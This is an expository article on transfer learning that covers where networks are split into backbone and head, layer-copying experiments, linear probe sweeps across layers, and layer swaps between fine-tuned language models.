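# Where transferable features sit inside a neural network

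## What it means to split a network into features and output

A neural network is a function made of simpler functions, called layers, that run one after another. The first layer receives the input as a list of numbers, or vector, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last list is the output. For an image classifier, the output gives a probability for each kind of object in a fixed set. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the outputs are close to the right answers. The vector (or set of vectors) that a layer outputs for a given input is the *representation* at that depth, and the individual numbers in it are *features*.

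Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data, so practitioners often start with one that is already trained. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a network that classifies handwritten English letters. Most of its layers should be useful for German handwriting too. The final step can't be reused because German has a different number of letters, so practitioners replace it and keep the rest, either unchanged or as a starting point for more training. Classifying English letters is the *source task*, which the network first trained on, and classifying German letters is the *target task*, which reuses the network's features.

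To put this in symbols, take a network with L layers and pick any depth k from 1 to L − 1. The network is then a composition of two functions:

prediction = g(h(x))

where x is the input, h is the first k layers and g is everything after them. The depth k is the *cut*. The part that practitioners reuse, h, is the *backbone*, and the part they build or retrain for one task is the *head*. Moving to a target task means throwing g away and training a new head g′, so that the new prediction is g′(h(x)). The copied layers in h are *frozen* if their weights stay fixed while g′ trains, and *fine-tuned* if their weights go on changing.

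The equation holds at every k, so it gives no reason to prefer one cut over another. It does settle one thing, though. With a frozen backbone, the new head receives x only through h(x), and nothing it does can bring back information that h has thrown out. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, state this with the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Deeper layers never hold more information about the input than shallower ones. They are often more useful anyway, because the information is in a more convenient form. (Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a lion, shown once as a picture and once as a dump of raw bytes. Only the picture would help a person get away in time.)

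A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on one layer's frozen representations to measure how convenient their form is for classification. If h_k is the representation at layer k, the probe computes softmax(W h_k + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one, and only W and b are trained. Because the probe can only draw flat boundaries between classes, a good score means that the layers below it had already separated the classes. Training the probe is also a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

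A linear head needs a single vector, but a representation often consists of many. A convolutional layer, the standard layer in image networks of the 2010s, applies the same small filters at every position of the image, so it outputs a grid with a vector of channel values at each position. *Pooling* reduces these vectors to one, for example by averaging each channel over the grid. Without pooling, a probe can be very large. The first layers of Inception v3, a popular network, output a few million features each, and Alain and Bengio note that a single probe there can take more storage than the entire model.

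Transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image models, work on a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. Each token has its own vector, and pooling usually means averaging these vectors or taking the vector of one special token. The layers are grouped into *transformer blocks*. In each block, one part (attention) moves information between tokens and another processes each token separately. Each part adds its result r(x) to the incoming vector x, giving x + r(x). The running vector that every block adds to is called the *residual stream*, and it has the same width from the first block to the last.

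### The cut before the output layer

Networks are usually split just before the output layer, so the features come from the last layer before it, called the *penultimate layer*. This convention comes from convolutional image classifiers, where the output layer has one set of weights per class and the score for "tabby cat" is a weighted sum of the penultimate features. Training therefore acts directly on the penultimate layer to make the classes linearly separable, and Alain and Bengio point out that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. The output layer has to be removed anyway, because it has one output per source class. The hope, as Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Head2Toe*, is that if one weighted sum of these features works on the source task, a different weighted sum should work on a similar target task.

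Researchers began testing this hope on a range of tasks in 2013. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had won a contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with a network of five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones (layers in which every output depends on every input). In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) froze a copy of that network and trained linear classifiers on its late layers to recognise the objects in Caltech-101, a much smaller dataset, from 30 images per class. The best result, 86.9%, came from layer 6 and beat the previous record, set by a combination of five hand-designed features, by 2.6 points. Layer 7, the penultimate layer, was generally one or two points worse than layer 6, and layer 5 reached at most 77.1%. They didn't test earlier layers because they thought those were unlikely to have richer semantic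 content.

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, did much the same with OverFeat, another ImageNet network, on tasks increasingly different from the source task: classifying scenes, identifying bird species, recognising attributes of people, and finding the same building in other photographs. On 67 kinds of indoor scene, a linear classifier on frozen features reached 69.0% with cropped and rotated training images added, against 64.0% for a specialised pipeline that took weeks to train. They also tested every layer on one object-classification benchmark. Accuracy rose with depth, apart from small dips, then fell in the last two fully connected layers. They used the first fully connected layer for their main experiments.

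So the early evidence for the penultimate layer only showed that late layers work well, with the very last ones slightly below the best. The penultimate layer remained the default anyway. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, removed only the output layer of their VGG networks, froze the rest, and scored 89.3 on the VOC 2007 classification benchmark, where the best earlier method pretrained on the same images had scored 82.4. In 2026, removing the output layer takes a line or two of code. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) removes it from ResNet-18 and trains a new linear layer on the remaining 512 features, using 30 images.

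### Three questions that share a word

People use "split" to mean the depth at which the architecture changes, the depth at which features stop being useful for other tasks, or the depth from which retraining should start. These three depths can differ within a single network.

A split based on architecture is the easiest to identify. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. The convolutional part ends in a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels, which the network flattens into 25,088 numbers and connects to 4,096 outputs. This first fully connected layer has 102.8 million parameters (weights and offsets). *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (2024) lists 16.8 million for the next layer and 4.1 million for the output layer, so about 123.6 million of the network's 138.4 million parameters come after the convolutions.

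Researchers cut VGG-16 in different places, and the choice has large consequences. Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *Feature Extraction for Plant Growth Estimation*, needed a fast classifier for the growth stages of canola and radish, so they kept only the convolutional layers. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026), which classifies malicious programs rendered as pictures, keeps two of the three fully connected layers and uses the 4,096 values from the penultimate layer. Both methods use "VGG-16 features", but their backbones differ by almost 120 million parameters. The meaning of "penultimate" also varies. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) defines it as the final layer before the classification head, which for VGG-16 is a layer in the convolutional part.

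Other architectures reduce or remove this problem. ResNet-18 averages its last grid down to 512 numbers and follows it with a single fully connected layer, which holds 513,000 of the network's 11.7 million parameters, so the end of the convolutional part and the penultimate layer are effectively the same place. A transformer's blocks all have the same structure, so only the output layer marks an obvious place to split. Even in VGG-16, the boundary depends partly on how the network is described. Simonyan and Zisserman rewrite its fully connected layers as convolutions at test time, with 7 × 7 filters for the first and 1 × 1 filters for the others, so that the network can run on images of any size.

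Whether features serve other tasks has to be tested by experiment. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, started from the observation that networks trained on photographs nearly all learn edge detectors and colour blobs in the first layer, whatever the task, while each unit in the output layer belongs to one class. Features must therefore change from general to specific somewhere between those layers. They measure how general features are by how well features learned on one task, A, work on a second task, B. *General* features serve both tasks, and *specific* features serve only A. The statement "layer 5 is general" therefore has meaning only for a specified pair of tasks. Yosinski and colleagues ran the test by copying the first n layers of one network into another and retraining the remaining layers.

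Where to begin retraining depends on the target dataset as well as the network. Yosinski and colleagues give a rule of thumb: freeze the copied layers if the dataset is small and those layers have many parameters, since fine-tuning would then overfit (fit the quirks of the few examples), and fine-tune them otherwise. Even general layers can gain from retraining. When Simonyan and Zisserman adapted VGG-16 to draw a box around an object, fine-tuning only the fully connected layers gave an error of 34.3%, and fine-tuning all the layers reduced it to 33.1%.

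An early object detector shows all three answers. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) trained the Krizhevsky architecture on ImageNet, then fitted linear classifiers to each of its last three layers before the output to detect objects in the VOC 2007 photographs. They did this once with the ImageNet weights frozen and once after fine-tuning. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

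| Layer supplying the features | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pool5 (end of the convolutional part) | 44.2 | 47.3 | 3.1 |
| fc6 (first fully connected layer) | 46.2 | 53.1 | 6.9 |
| fc7 (penultimate layer) | 44.7 | 54.2 | 9.5 |

The architecture changes after pool5, but the best frozen features are one layer later, at fc6, and after fine-tuning the best are at fc7. The frozen gap between fc6 and fc7 is only 1.5 points, but Donahue and colleagues saw the same ordering on Caltech-101 with the same architecture, so it is probably real. Girshick and colleagues took the small gain from fine-tuning at pool5 to mean that the convolutional features were already general and that most of the improvement came from learning new classifiers on top of them. If so, retraining could start at fc6 with little loss in performance. The table can't confirm that, because their fine-tuning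 also changed the convolutional layers.

### What depends on the choice

For a target task with ten classes and a ResNet-18 backbone, a linear head on the penultimate layer has 5,130 parameters to fit. Fine-tuning the whole network adjusts more than 11 million, which is hard to do well with a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning also takes more computation and storage, because every training step goes forwards and backwards through the whole network and every target task needs its own copy of the weights. The output of a frozen backbone needs computing only once per image. Evci and colleagues trained a linear head on features chosen from all layers of a frozen network. Across 19 target tasks, their method matched the average accuracy of fine-tuning with 0.6% of the training arithmetic and 1% of the storage. For very large backbones, these savings can be the deciding reason to keep the network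 frozen. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model with 7 billion parameters that stays frozen by default and still gives strong results in tasks such as object detection and depth estimation.

Evci and colleagues found that a linear head on the penultimate layer is as accurate as fine-tuning when the target images resemble ImageNet, and less accurate when they don't. They suggest that the source network may discard information that the target task needs but the source task doesn't. Splitting the network earlier would keep more of that information, but in a less convenient form. The penultimate layer isn't always the best choice in newer models either. *Perception Encoder* (2025) found the best general-purpose features of a large vision model in its intermediate layers, and *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) found that the useful depth varies with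 how a model was pretrained. Middle layers can also work better than the last one in language models.

Researchers have looked for the boundary by copying layers from one network into another, fitting probes at every depth, measuring how much late layers compress their input, and comparing which layers are worth freezing or retraining. In a smaller body of theoretical work, they have studied when shared features should exist at all. They have also used tables, physical equations and molecules to test whether the findings from photographs and text hold for data with less structure.

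## Experiments that copy layers from one network to another

The most direct way to test whether a layer's features are useful for a second task is to use them for that task, as Yosinski and colleagues did in 2014. Most later layer-copying experiments are variations on theirs.

### The protocol

Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, creating two classification tasks, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained one network on each task, baseA on A and baseB on B, using the eight-layer architecture of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton.

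Then, for each number n from 1 to 7, they built four more networks, all of which train on task B:

| Network | Source of the first n layers | Copied layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AnB | baseA | frozen |
| BnB | baseB | frozen |
| AnB+ | baseA | fine-tuned |
| BnB+ | baseB | fine-tuned |

In all four types of network, the other 8 − n layers start from random weights. A3B, for example, has three frozen layers from the network trained on A and five new layers that learn to classify B's images from the frozen layers' output. Yosinski and colleagues also ran every experiment with A and B swapped, and they used four random splits of the classes. They stopped at n = 7 because copying all eight layers leaves nothing to train.

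The most important comparison is between A3B and baseB. If A3B does just as well, then the first three layers of baseA are general with respect to B. If it does worse, the obvious explanation is that those layers are specific to A, but the cause could also be broken *co-adaptation*. Layers that train together come to depend on each other's details, and training new upper layers may never produce as good a fit with the frozen lower layers as the original upper layers had. This can reduce accuracy even when the features are good for the task.

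B3B measures the accuracy lost by cutting the network and retraining the layers above the cut. Its frozen layers come from a network trained on B, so they can't be specific to the wrong task. They also provide enough information, because baseB's original upper layers reach full accuracy from the same features. Any loss relative to baseB must therefore come from gradient descent failing to find a good solution again when it retrains the upper layers.

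The loss from copying therefore splits into two parts:

total loss = acc(baseB) − acc(AnB)

co-adaptation loss = acc(baseB) − acc(BnB)

specificity loss = acc(BnB) − acc(AnB)

Here acc is accuracy on images from task B that the network did not train on, and the last two lines add up to the first. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | n = 4 | n = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| acc(baseB) | 60 | 60 |
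| acc(BnB) | 54 | 59 |
| acc(AnB) | 52 | 53 |
| Total loss | 8 | 7 |
| Co-adaptation loss | 6 | 1 |
| Specificity loss | 2 | 6 |

The BnB row shows that three quarters of the loss at layer 4 comes from splitting the network there, while nearly all the loss at layer 7 comes from features that suit A's classes better than B's. Without that row, the two layers would look about equally bad at transferring.

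The subtraction assumes that breaking co-adaptation lowers performance by the same amount whether the copied layers come from baseA or baseB. This is reasonable when A and B are random halves of the same dataset, since the two networks are then statistically interchangeable. It is less reasonable when the tasks differ in size or difficulty. If A has far more data than B, the specificity loss can be negative, because A's features may work better on B than B's own.

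### What happened at each layer

BaseB classified 62.5% of its validation images correctly. (The same architecture gets 57.5% on all 1,000 classes, which is a harder task because there are more ways to be wrong.)

The same-task control, BnB, matched the base level for n = 1 and 2. It fell below that level from n = 3 to 6, with the largest losses at 4 and 5, and had almost recovered by 6 and 7. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the recovery to having only one or two layers near the output left to relearn, which is easy for gradient descent. They hadn't expected the middle of the network to be the hardest place to cut.

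The transfer network, AnB, also did almost as well as the base network for n = 1 and 2, so the second layer is general for this pair of tasks, as are the edge and colour detectors in the first. The loss was slight at n = 3, larger from 4 to 7, and about 8 points at n = 7. Judging by the comparison with BnB, most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 came from co-adaptation, and most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 came from specificity.

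These results place the boundary at different layers for different purposes. For someone who plans to freeze the copied layers, the total loss matters whatever its cause, and in this network it becomes a problem around layer 3 or 4. The features themselves become specific later, around layer 6, the first fully connected layer. That agrees with Girshick and colleagues' conclusion from object detection that the convolutional features were already general.

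Fine-tuning removed the drop in accuracy. BnB+ performed like baseB at every n, so co-adaptation only hurts performance when the layers on one side of the cut are frozen. AnB+ beat baseB by 1.6 points on average over all values of n, and by 2.1 points when at least five layers were copied. Longer training doesn't explain this gain, because AnB+ and BnB+ both trained for 450,000 steps after their base network's 450,000, and AnB+ still beat BnB+ by 1.4 points on average and by 1.7 with at least five copied layers. Training first on other images helped even though the target task had 645,000 images, and even when only one layer was copied and all layers kept training afterwards. Practitioners had mostly seen transfer as a remedy for small datasets.

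### Tasks that are further apart

A random split of ImageNet makes A and B very similar. The dataset has 13 kinds of cat, from tabby to cheetah, so each half gets six or seven of them, and a network trained on either half learns features that help to tell cats apart. To test less similar tasks, Yosinski and colleagues also split the classes into 551 man-made things and 449 natural ones. They used ImageNet's hierarchy to sort most of the classes and sorted the remaining 68 by hand, putting pizza with the man-made things and strawberry with the natural ones.

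The loss from frozen layers grew faster with depth on the man-made/natural split than on the random splits. At the last copied layer it was 25 points, compared with 8 for the random splits. The paper reports no same-task control for the man-made and natural tasks, so the 25 points can't be divided exactly between co-adaptation and specificity. But co-adaptation caused very little loss at layer 7 in the random splits, so most of the 25 points probably come from specificity.

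Yosinski and colleagues also tried freezing layers with random weights. Accuracy dropped quickly over layers 1 and 2 and was near chance from layer 3 on, so features from even a distant task were much better than random ones. Earlier researchers had found that random filters work almost as well as learned ones, but they used networks of two or three layers and the small Caltech-101 dataset. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the trained networks in that comparison were overfitting, which made the random filters look better than they were. The near-chance results are also partly due to optimisation problems. The network with three random layers failed to converge, and they note that other settings might have done better.

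Huang, Pan and Lei (2019), in *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gap between source and target. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radar echoes instead of light. The target task was to distinguish three kinds of ship in satellite radar images, with only 100 training images of each kind and 346 test images. They used the five convolutional layers of the Krizhevsky architecture, which scored 84.4% when trained on the ships from scratch. The table gives the accuracy when they copied and froze the first k layers from networks trained on other tasks.

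| Source task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | 89.0 | 85.8 | 84.7 | 85.8 | 77.7 |
| Land cover in radar images | 89.7 | 89.9 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 85.3 |
| Military vehicles in radar images | 90.2 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 85.1 |
| ImageNet, then land cover, then vehicles | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 74.9 |

The first layer transfers almost as well from photographs as from radar images. Later layers transfer less well from photographs than from radar images, and transferring the fifth layer from photographs gives worse results than training from scratch. Huang and colleagues call a layer general if copying and freezing it beats training from scratch. By that rule, the ImageNet features are general up to layer 4, but the margin at layer 3 is only one of 346 test images (84.7% against 84.4%), so the rule can't reliably locate the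 boundary.

Their same-task control hardly changed with k, so they ignored co-adaptation. This differs from the original result, perhaps because a network trained on 300 images learns too little in its middle layers for a cut there to hurt performance. The small dataset also explains why frozen layers beat the base network here, which never happened with 645,000 images.

The training task matters as well as the kind of image. In a smaller network that Huang and colleagues first trained to reconstruct unlabelled radar images, the copied features did worse than training from scratch at layer 2 (84.8% against 85.6%), and layer 5 reached only 68.0%. Training the same network on the military vehicles afterwards raised layer 5 to 85.8%. In the upper layers, features learned by reconstructing radar images were therefore less useful than features learned by labelling photographs, though the comparison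 is rough because the two results come from different architectures. Researchers have since run the protocol on networks that solve differential equations, where the inputs aren't images.

### What gets copied besides features

Copied weights could help for reasons unrelated to useful features. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) looked for such reasons in medical imaging, where starting from ImageNet weights was standard practice. They used about 250,000 retinal photographs, to detect a complication of diabetes, and 223,000 chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one.

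On the retina images, ResNet-50 scored 96.4% from random weights and 96.7% from ImageNet weights. A plain convolutional network with 1.1 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size, scored 95.8% either way. On the chest X-rays, ImageNet weights helped with some conditions and hurt slightly with others. When Raghu and colleagues cut the retina data to 5,000 images, ImageNet weights helped ResNet-50 more, raising its score from 92.2% to 94.6%. But a smaller network scored 93.6% on those images from random weights, so they think pretraining mostly compensates for using a network too large for the data.

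ImageNet weights did make training faster, and Raghu and colleagues located that benefit by copying only some of the layers, a method they call *weight transfusion*. Unlike in the 2014 protocol, no layers are frozen, so the copied and random layers all train on the medical task. The researchers counted the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 91%. The lowest layers of ResNet-50 gave the largest speed-up, and the first convolution alone gave more than any later group of layers, though each of those groups contains several. The researchers conclude that meaningful reuse is confined to the lowest two stages of the network.

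That conclusion holds for speed, but less clearly for accuracy. With 5,000 retina images, copying only the first convolution gave 92.9%, which recovers 0.7 of the 2.4 points that full copying gains. The other 1.7 points must come from higher layers, or from something other than features.

To test the second possibility, they kept the scale of the pretrained weights without the features. For each layer, they drew new random weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights. Training sped up substantially. With 10,000 retina images, this initialisation scored 94.4%, against 93.3% for ordinary random weights and 94.8% for the real pretrained ones, so almost three quarters of the accuracy gain here came without any pretrained features. They also replaced the first convolution with hand-made edge detectors (Gabor filters) and got the same effect as copying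 it from ImageNet, so that layer's contribution is generic enough to design by hand.

Raghu and colleagues also found that small changes in a layer during fine-tuning are not reliable evidence that the target task is reusing it, though they are commonly read that way. In ResNet-50, the lower layers barely changed even when they started from random weights. A layer can stay nearly the same because the network is large enough to learn the task without changing it much.

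A follow-up, *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022), found more reuse. After fine-tuning, it reset the network's layers to their starting weights and measured how much performance dropped. Networks that started from ImageNet weights had undergone few critical changes, which suggests that they reused the copied layers. As the target dataset grew, the switch from reuse to adaptation happened closer to the input, because more data let the network change more of what it had copied.

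Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, disrupted the visual features in the target images by cutting each image into equal square blocks and shuffling them. Blocks of 224 × 224 pixels leave the image unchanged. With 1 × 1 blocks, every pixel lands in a random place, leaving no edge, texture or shape for a pretrained feature to detect. Only the overall distribution of pixel values, which they call low-level statistics, survives. They compared networks trained from ImageNet weights with networks trained from random weights, updating all layers in both cases.

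For photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of ImageNet weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, as it should if the advantage comes from reusing features. For quick hand-drawn sketches it didn't shrink, so something else was helping there. Training speed was different again. Networks with ImageNet weights learned at about the same speed whatever the block size, while networks with random weights slowed down drastically. So the speed benefit doesn't depend on the features matching the images, which fits what Raghu and colleagues found with rescaled random weights. (The two groups disagree a little about chest X-rays. Neyshabur and colleagues saw improved accuracy from ImageNet weights, where Raghu and colleagues saw mixed results.)

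They also asked where two trained networks end up relative to each other. Treat all the weights of a network as one point θ, and the loss as a height above that point. Given two trained networks, θ₁ and θ₂, evaluate every network on the straight line between them:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, for λ from 0 to 1

Accuracy usually collapses halfway along the line between two unrelated networks, where their weights are averaged. This happened with two networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. It did not happen with two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights, and some networks along the line between them were slightly better than either end. The fine-tuned networks were also much closer together, with a distance of 193 on photographs, against 815 for the pair trained from scratch. So copied weights also determine which region of solutions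 a network settles in, which matters for anyone who wants to move layers between fine-tuned models.

Neyshabur and colleagues measured how *critical* each part of the network is by moving that part's weights back towards their starting values while leaving everything else as trained. A part is critical if its weights must stay close to their trained values to keep the loss low. The measure is small if the weights can move most of the way back, and tolerate a lot of added noise on the way, without the loss rising much. They found that parts become more critical towards the output, which agrees with the idea that later features are more specialised to the target task. The first convolution was also critical, though, so criticality did not increase steadily with depth.

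### Layer copying in transformers

In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to BERT, a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in missing words. They kept the first k layers, gave the rest random weights, and fine-tuned the whole model on a language task. This is closer to AnB+ than to AnB because no layers are frozen. The comparison is also more forgiving in transformers than it was in the convolutional networks of 2014, because the residual stream lets a network learn to bypass an unhelpful randomised block.

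They ran this on three tasks (the sentiment of film reviews, whether a passage answers a question, and whether a sentence is grammatical), with 500, 5,000 or 50,000 training examples where the data allowed. With large datasets, most of the gain came from the earliest layers, perhaps because there was enough data to learn a substitute for the later ones. With small datasets, the middle and later layers mattered more. The tasks also differed when each had 5,000 examples. The benefit for matching questions to answers came almost entirely from the first four layers, while performance on sentiment fell most without the middle layers.

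They also shuffled the order of BERT's pretrained layers before fine-tuning. This kept every pretrained weight and the general scale of the weights, but on average the model did little better than one that started from random weights. So weight scale, which explained much of the benefit for retinal images, explains little of it in BERT. The benefit of copying layers depends on their working together in sequence, which is a useful form of co-adaptation.

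By 2026, researchers were moving layers between much larger models, often without any retraining. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026, *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*) fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to reason step by step in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. The French model averaged 72.4% on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and code. A model that took the same French questions but reasoned in English got 75.0%. The researchers then replaced layers 13 to 22 of the French model (out of 36, counting from 0) with the same layers of the English model and changed nothing else. The score rose to 74.7%, and the model still reasoned in French.

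As a control with the same purpose as BnB, they took the replacement layers from the German or Chinese model, and the improvement disappeared. The gain therefore comes from something in the English model's middle layers, not from simply mixing two models. They also slid a ten-layer window along the whole network. Early layers from the English model kept the reasoning in French but added little accuracy, while windows that reached beyond layer 22 made the model switch to another language. For Chinese, even the original window made about 60% of the reasoning traces drift into English, and a shorter one, layers 13 to 20, closed only 27% of the gap.

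The shared layers are in the middle of this network, with language-specific layers on both sides, rather than at the bottom with all the specific layers above them. This makes sense because French and English differ at both the input and the output. Two random halves of ImageNet have the same kind of input and differ only in their labels, so only the late layers need to differ.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) reports a much worse result from transplanting layers. The researchers adapted two copies of a 22-layer French text model to medicine. One trained only on filling in masked words. The other spent most of its training on predicting the next word, then returned to masked words, and it averaged 61.6 on medical tasks against 58.9 for the first. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during the next-word phase removed nearly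 all of this advantage, leaving an average of 59.3, while freezing layers 8 to 14 removed almost none, leaving 61.2. So the low layers had to change for the benefit to appear.

Copying the improved low layers into the weaker model did not carry the benefit over. Touchent and de la Clergerie tested this with a linear probe on the medical task that had the largest gap, 7.1 points. Copying layers 0 to 7 made the weaker model 0.9 points worse, and copying layers 15 to 21 made it 0.4 points worse. Copying layers 8 to 14, which hadn't needed to change, recovered 2.5 points, or 35% of the gap. They attribute the low-layer result to co-adaptation, meaning that the new low layers don't match the middle and upper layers that had trained alongside the old ones. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the damage from transplanting alone by copying layers between two models trained in the same way,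 as the 2014 control did. Losses of 0.9 and 0.4 points over three runs could also be noise.

The models in each pair started from the same pretrained weights, so a shared start isn't enough to make layers interchangeable. Swaps worked between models trained with the same objective in different languages and failed between models trained with different objectives. The difference in objectives might explain this, but the two pairs also differ in model size by a factor of about 50.

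### What the protocol can establish, and its cost

AnB and BnB have the same architecture, the same number of frozen layers and the same training on B, and differ only in whether the copied layers were learned on A or B. A difference in accuracy beyond the noise between runs is therefore caused by learning those layers on A instead of B. Measurements that only observe a trained network, such as how little a layer changes during fine-tuning, can't rule out other explanations in this way, as the retina experiments showed.

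But the effect depends on the pair of tasks. In the same architecture, performance at the last copied layer fell 8 points on one split of ImageNet and 25 on another. The effect also depends on the amount of target data, as the BERT and medical-image experiments showed, and on the network. When Huang and colleagues copied layers from the vehicle task in a smaller architecture, the results were worse than training from scratch at every depth, although the same source task helped the larger architecture at every depth.

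The protocol also never tests a layer on its own. A5B freezes layers 1 to 5 together, so its score describes everything below the cut, and a poor result at layer 5 could begin further down. And a loss is always a loss for a particular way of training. Co-adaptation costs accuracy because gradient descent fails to find a solution that is known to exist, and a better training method might find it. None of this directly gives the best depth from which to start retraining, which is a separate experiment. (*IRIS* (2026) runs it on vision transformers across nine tasks, and finds that unfreezing too few or too many blocks hurts.)

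In 2014, training each network took about 9.5 days on a GPU. One random split, with all four kinds of copy at seven depths in both directions plus the two base networks, requires 58 networks, or about 550 GPU-days. Yosinski and colleagues could do only a few runs per layer, so they averaged the fine-tuning gains over several depths. GPUs are far faster now, but researchers still don't train pairs of large language models from scratch just to compare their layers. Recent experiments therefore tend to start from one public model and fine-tune it twice, or skip the retraining above the cut.

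Other studies replace the layer-copying protocol with measurements that take less computation. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) describes a 12-block vision transformer that searches telescope images for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. The team trained it on simulations and then adapted it to real images. To choose which blocks to freeze, they fitted a classifier to each block and measured how much each block's representations changed when they trained the whole network on the real data. Classification accuracy stayed below 80% up to block 8 and rose to 92% at block 9, so they froze blocks 1 to 8 and retrained the rest.

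But blocks 1 and 2 had changed substantially. The team froze them anyway, reasoning that the classifier couldn't yet separate lenses from other galaxies at that depth. Results from BERT give reason to doubt this argument. Classifiers fitted to the model's first six layers performed close to chance on all three tasks that Tamkin and colleagues tested, yet keeping those layers' pretrained weights gave large gains once the whole model was fine-tuned.

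## Probing every layer of image models

Copying layers between networks is slow because it requires training a new network for each depth. In a probe sweep, researchers instead freeze a single network, train only a linear probe at each depth, and compare the probes' scores.

### How a sweep works

The starting point is a trained network and a set of labelled images for the target task, divided into training, validation and test images. The sweep has five steps:

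1. Run every image through the network once and save the representation at each layer.
2. Pool each representation into a single vector.
3. Fit a linear probe to the training images at each layer.
4. Score every probe on the validation images and choose the layer with the best score.
5. Report the accuracy of that layer's probe on the test images.

The highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. If you use the same images to choose a layer and to score it, the score comes out too high, so step 4 needs separate images.

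The pooling in step 2 helps keep the probes from overfitting. Without it, a probe on an early block of ResNet-50 would receive about 200,000 numbers per image instead of 256, and its score might be a poor measure of the layer. Alain and Bengio also tried keeping a random subset of the features, the same ones for every image.

### Accuracy on the training task

Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and each probe had to predict the same 1,000 classes as the network. A probe on the input got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point, at a place where the grid shrinks and the number of channels doubles.

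On the task a network was trained on, linear probes almost always do better on deeper layers, but early layers can still be general. Yosinski and colleagues found that the first two layers of a different network moved to a new task with almost no loss, even though a probe after the first block of ResNet-50 is wrong 94% of the time. An edge detector is useful for nearly any image task, but edges alone don't separate a tabby from a cheetah. A layer-copying experiment tests whether new upper layers can build on a layer's features, while a probe sweep tests whether a linear classifier can use them as they are. The sweep is more relevant for someone who plans to put a linear head on a frozen backbone.

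### Target tasks at different distances

The pattern changes when the probes learn a different task. Azizpour, Razavian and colleagues (2014), in *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation*, compared the late layers of the Krizhevsky architecture, trained on ImageNet, on a range of target tasks. They ordered the tasks by hand, from most to least similar to ImageNet classification: classifying objects and scenes, recognising attributes, telling breeds or species apart, recognising actions, and finding other photographs of the same building or object.

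The output layer, with its 1,000 class scores, worked best for the objects in VOC 2007, which are a subset of ImageNet's classes. Layer 7, the second fully connected layer, was best for object attributes and indoor scenes. Layer 6, the first fully connected layer, was best for all the other tasks, which were further from ImageNet. Azizpour and colleagues therefore consider layer 6 the most general choice when the target task is unknown. In a simplified test on the photograph-finding tasks, performance dropped sharply from layer 6 to layer 5.

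How distant a task is also depends on the source task. Training the same architecture on photographs of scenes instead of ImageNet improved the layer 6 features' score on indoor scenes from 64.9% to 69.3%, but lowered their score on identifying cat and dog breeds from 78.4% to 49.9%.

This is good evidence that the best layer moves towards the input as the target task gets further from the training task. However, the order of the tasks was a judgement, and the furthest group used no classifier. Those tasks compare photographs by the distance between their representations, so some of the difference between near and far tasks may come from the change in method.

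### Probing inside transformer blocks

Most researchers probe vision transformers at the residual stream after each block. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) also probed inside the blocks.

Each block normalises its vectors twice, once before attention and once before the feedforward part, which processes each token separately. The standard feedforward part computes

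FFN(x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

where W₁ is a matrix that makes the vector wider (usually four times wider), σ is a simple nonlinear function and W₂ is a matrix that brings the vector back to its original width. This gives eight places to probe per block: two normalisations, attention, two additions to the residual stream, and the outputs of W₁, σ and W₂. The output of σ is the *feedforward activation*.

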